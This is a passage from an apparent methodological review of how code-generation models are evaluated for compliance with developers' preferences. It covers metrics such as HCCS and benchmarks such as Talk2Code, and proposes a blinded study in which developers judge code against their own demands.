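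Across six model families, HCCS had a correlation of 0.92 with pass@1. The paper concludes that the two are related but "structurally distinct", noting that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest HCCS of the base models but not the highest pass@1. A correlation of 0.92 means pass@1 accounts for about 85% of the variation in HCCS between models, which leaves little for HCCS to add when ranking them. But with only six models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.99, so the result doesn't establish whether the measures are distinct or nearly interchangeable.

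A high correlation across models also doesn't mean that the measures agree about individual programs. If every model wrote readable code in half of its correct programs, models that solved more problems would also write more programs that were both correct and readable. But you couldn't tell whether a particular program was readable from the fact that it was correct.

The training experiment is better evidence that HCCS measures something other than correctness. Training on pairs of programs ranked by HCCS raised the score by 16 points and lowered pass@1 by one percentage point. If HCCS only measured correctness, it could hardly have risen so much while pass@1 fell.

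The paper also reports that developers took 28% less time on average to review code optimised for HCCS, and that the share of defects they found rose by 15 percentage points.

These results don't establish the value of compliance itself, because HCCS combines compliance with qualities that may suit everyone, such as readability. Readable code could be quicker to review whether or not it follows the reviewer's preferred style. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some reviewers code written to their own profile and others equally readable code written to someone else's.

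Outcomes can also show that a joint score is too strict. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, had 49 experienced programmers rate generated code. The programmers generally valued correct code, but they also valued some code that failed its unit tests. A program that is missing one check may still save a developer most of the work, yet a joint score gives it no credit. The same is probably true of a program that meets every requirement except for a docstring.

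### Different users with the same task

*Talk2Code* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, tests whether models can adapt to users with different levels of experience. It defines six types of user at three levels: novice (product managers and students outside computer science), intermediate (hobbyists and computer science students), and expert (software engineers and senior developers). Each task has a different dialogue for each type, making 2,664 dialogues. Novices start with vague requests in simple language, while experts are concise and technical.

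In one part of the test, the model reads a finished dialogue without its final code and writes the program. In the other, it talks to a simulated user, played by Llama 3.3 70B, for up to ten turns before writing the program. Unit tests score the code in both parts, and GPT-4o rates the simulated conversations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity, mental effort and support for learning. These are some of the results from the conversations:

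| Model | Solved, novice | Rating, novice | Solved, expert | Rating, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 3.85 | 36% | 3.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 3.13 | 39% | 3.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28% | 3.37 | 29% | 2.77 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9% | 3.61 | 14% | 3.56 |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. With simulated novices, GLM-4-9B got a higher rating than DeepSeek-R1 even though it solved about a quarter as many tasks. A real novice probably wouldn't enjoy the better conversation if it ended in broken code. Yang and colleagues report good agreement between GPT-4o and three experts on 200 dialogues (a kappa of 0.78), but the experts, like GPT-4o, were rating conversations they hadn't taken part in.

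The published figures for Claude Sonnet 4 with novices look like a mistake. They show it passing 34% of the tests but completely solving 46% of the tasks, so the two numbers may have been swapped.

The larger limitation for measuring compliance is that the code gets the same tests whoever asked for it. A program with no comments scores as well for a novice as for an expert. Yang and colleagues have views on what suits each user. In one example, a novice asks how a dictionary works in a program that converts musical notes to numbers of beats. They criticise models for answering with long manual parsing code, and prefer a single line that looks up every note. Some novices might find a plain loop easier to follow, but finding out would require asking them.

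Simulated users need checking too. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), for example, a language model compares a simulated developer's reply with the real developer's, and scores differences in intent separately from differences in style. This comparison tests whether the simulation behaves like the developer, but not whether the developer would have liked the resulting code.

### Letting developers judge their own demands

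Studies rarely ask the person who set a requirement to rate the resulting code. The developers in CodeAlignBench came close, but they wrote their instructions after choosing between finished programs. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), two PhD students checked 91 claims about developers' preferences that had been inferred from the developers' past sessions with coding agents. Each student found at least weak support for about 87% of the claims, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.57. The developers themselves could have said which claims were true. Model judges can't replace developers' ratings, because they often disagree with developers about which code is better.

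A more informative study would have developers set demands for their own work and then judge code without knowing its compliance score:

1. **Collect demands.** Each developer brings several real tasks and writes down how the code should read or perform before seeing any solutions. They also agree on a pass condition for each demand.
2. **Prepare pairs of programs.** Both programs in a pair pass the same unit tests, but only one meets the demand. Where possible, the researchers make one by editing the other, so that little else differs.
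3. **Hide the source.** The developer sees the programs in random order, without model names or scores.
4. **Record the choice and what follows.** The developer rates each program, picks one to keep and edits it until they would use it. The researchers record how long this takes and which lines change.
5. **Ask about compliance last.** The developer then says whether each program met the demand.

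The last step separates two reasons a compliance score might fail to predict ratings. If the developer disagrees with the verifier about whether the code complied, the check is faulty. If they agree but the developer likes both programs equally, the demand didn't matter much to the developer.

In *MPCODER* (2024), people compared the styles of two programs without knowing which method had produced each. But they were judging resemblance to a reference program, not whether the code suited them.

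Even if the score is hidden, developers who asked for comments can see whether the code has any, and they may favour the compliant program just to be consistent with their earlier request. Waiting a week between collecting the requirements and showing the code would reduce this effect. The editing record also provides a check, because a developer who gives uncommented code a low rating but never adds a comment probably didn't need one.

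The study also needs a control for general quality. The researchers can score each program against the developer's own demands and against another developer's demands for a similar task, and then fit

$$\text{rating} = \text{task average} + b_1 \cdot \text{correct} + b_2 \cdot \text{own} + b_3 \cdot \text{other}$$

where "own" and "other" are the shares of each set of demands that the program meets. This requires some incorrect programs as well as the matched pairs. If *b*₂ is clearly larger than *b*₃, developers value code that meets their own demands in particular. If the two are about equal, the compliance score is mostly measuring qualities that any developer would like, and a fixed standard might do as well. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* uses a similar control, comparing guidance based on a developer's own history with guidance based on a random developer's.

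Such a study could be fairly small. If developers choose the compliant program 60% of the time, about 200 independent pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Choices by the same developer are related, so the study would need more pairs than that, and 50 developers judging six pairs each would be a reasonable minimum. Finding out which kinds of demand matter, or whether novices and experts differ, would take a study several times as large.

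Interviews could help explain the results. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) see a need for a cohesive theory of how professionals evaluate such code, and plan to interview 20 to 50 of them. Their method includes repeatedly asking why someone prefers a practice until they reach the goal behind it. For example, a developer who demands short functions might want code that is easy to test. An evaluator who knew that could check whether compliant programs were easier to test.
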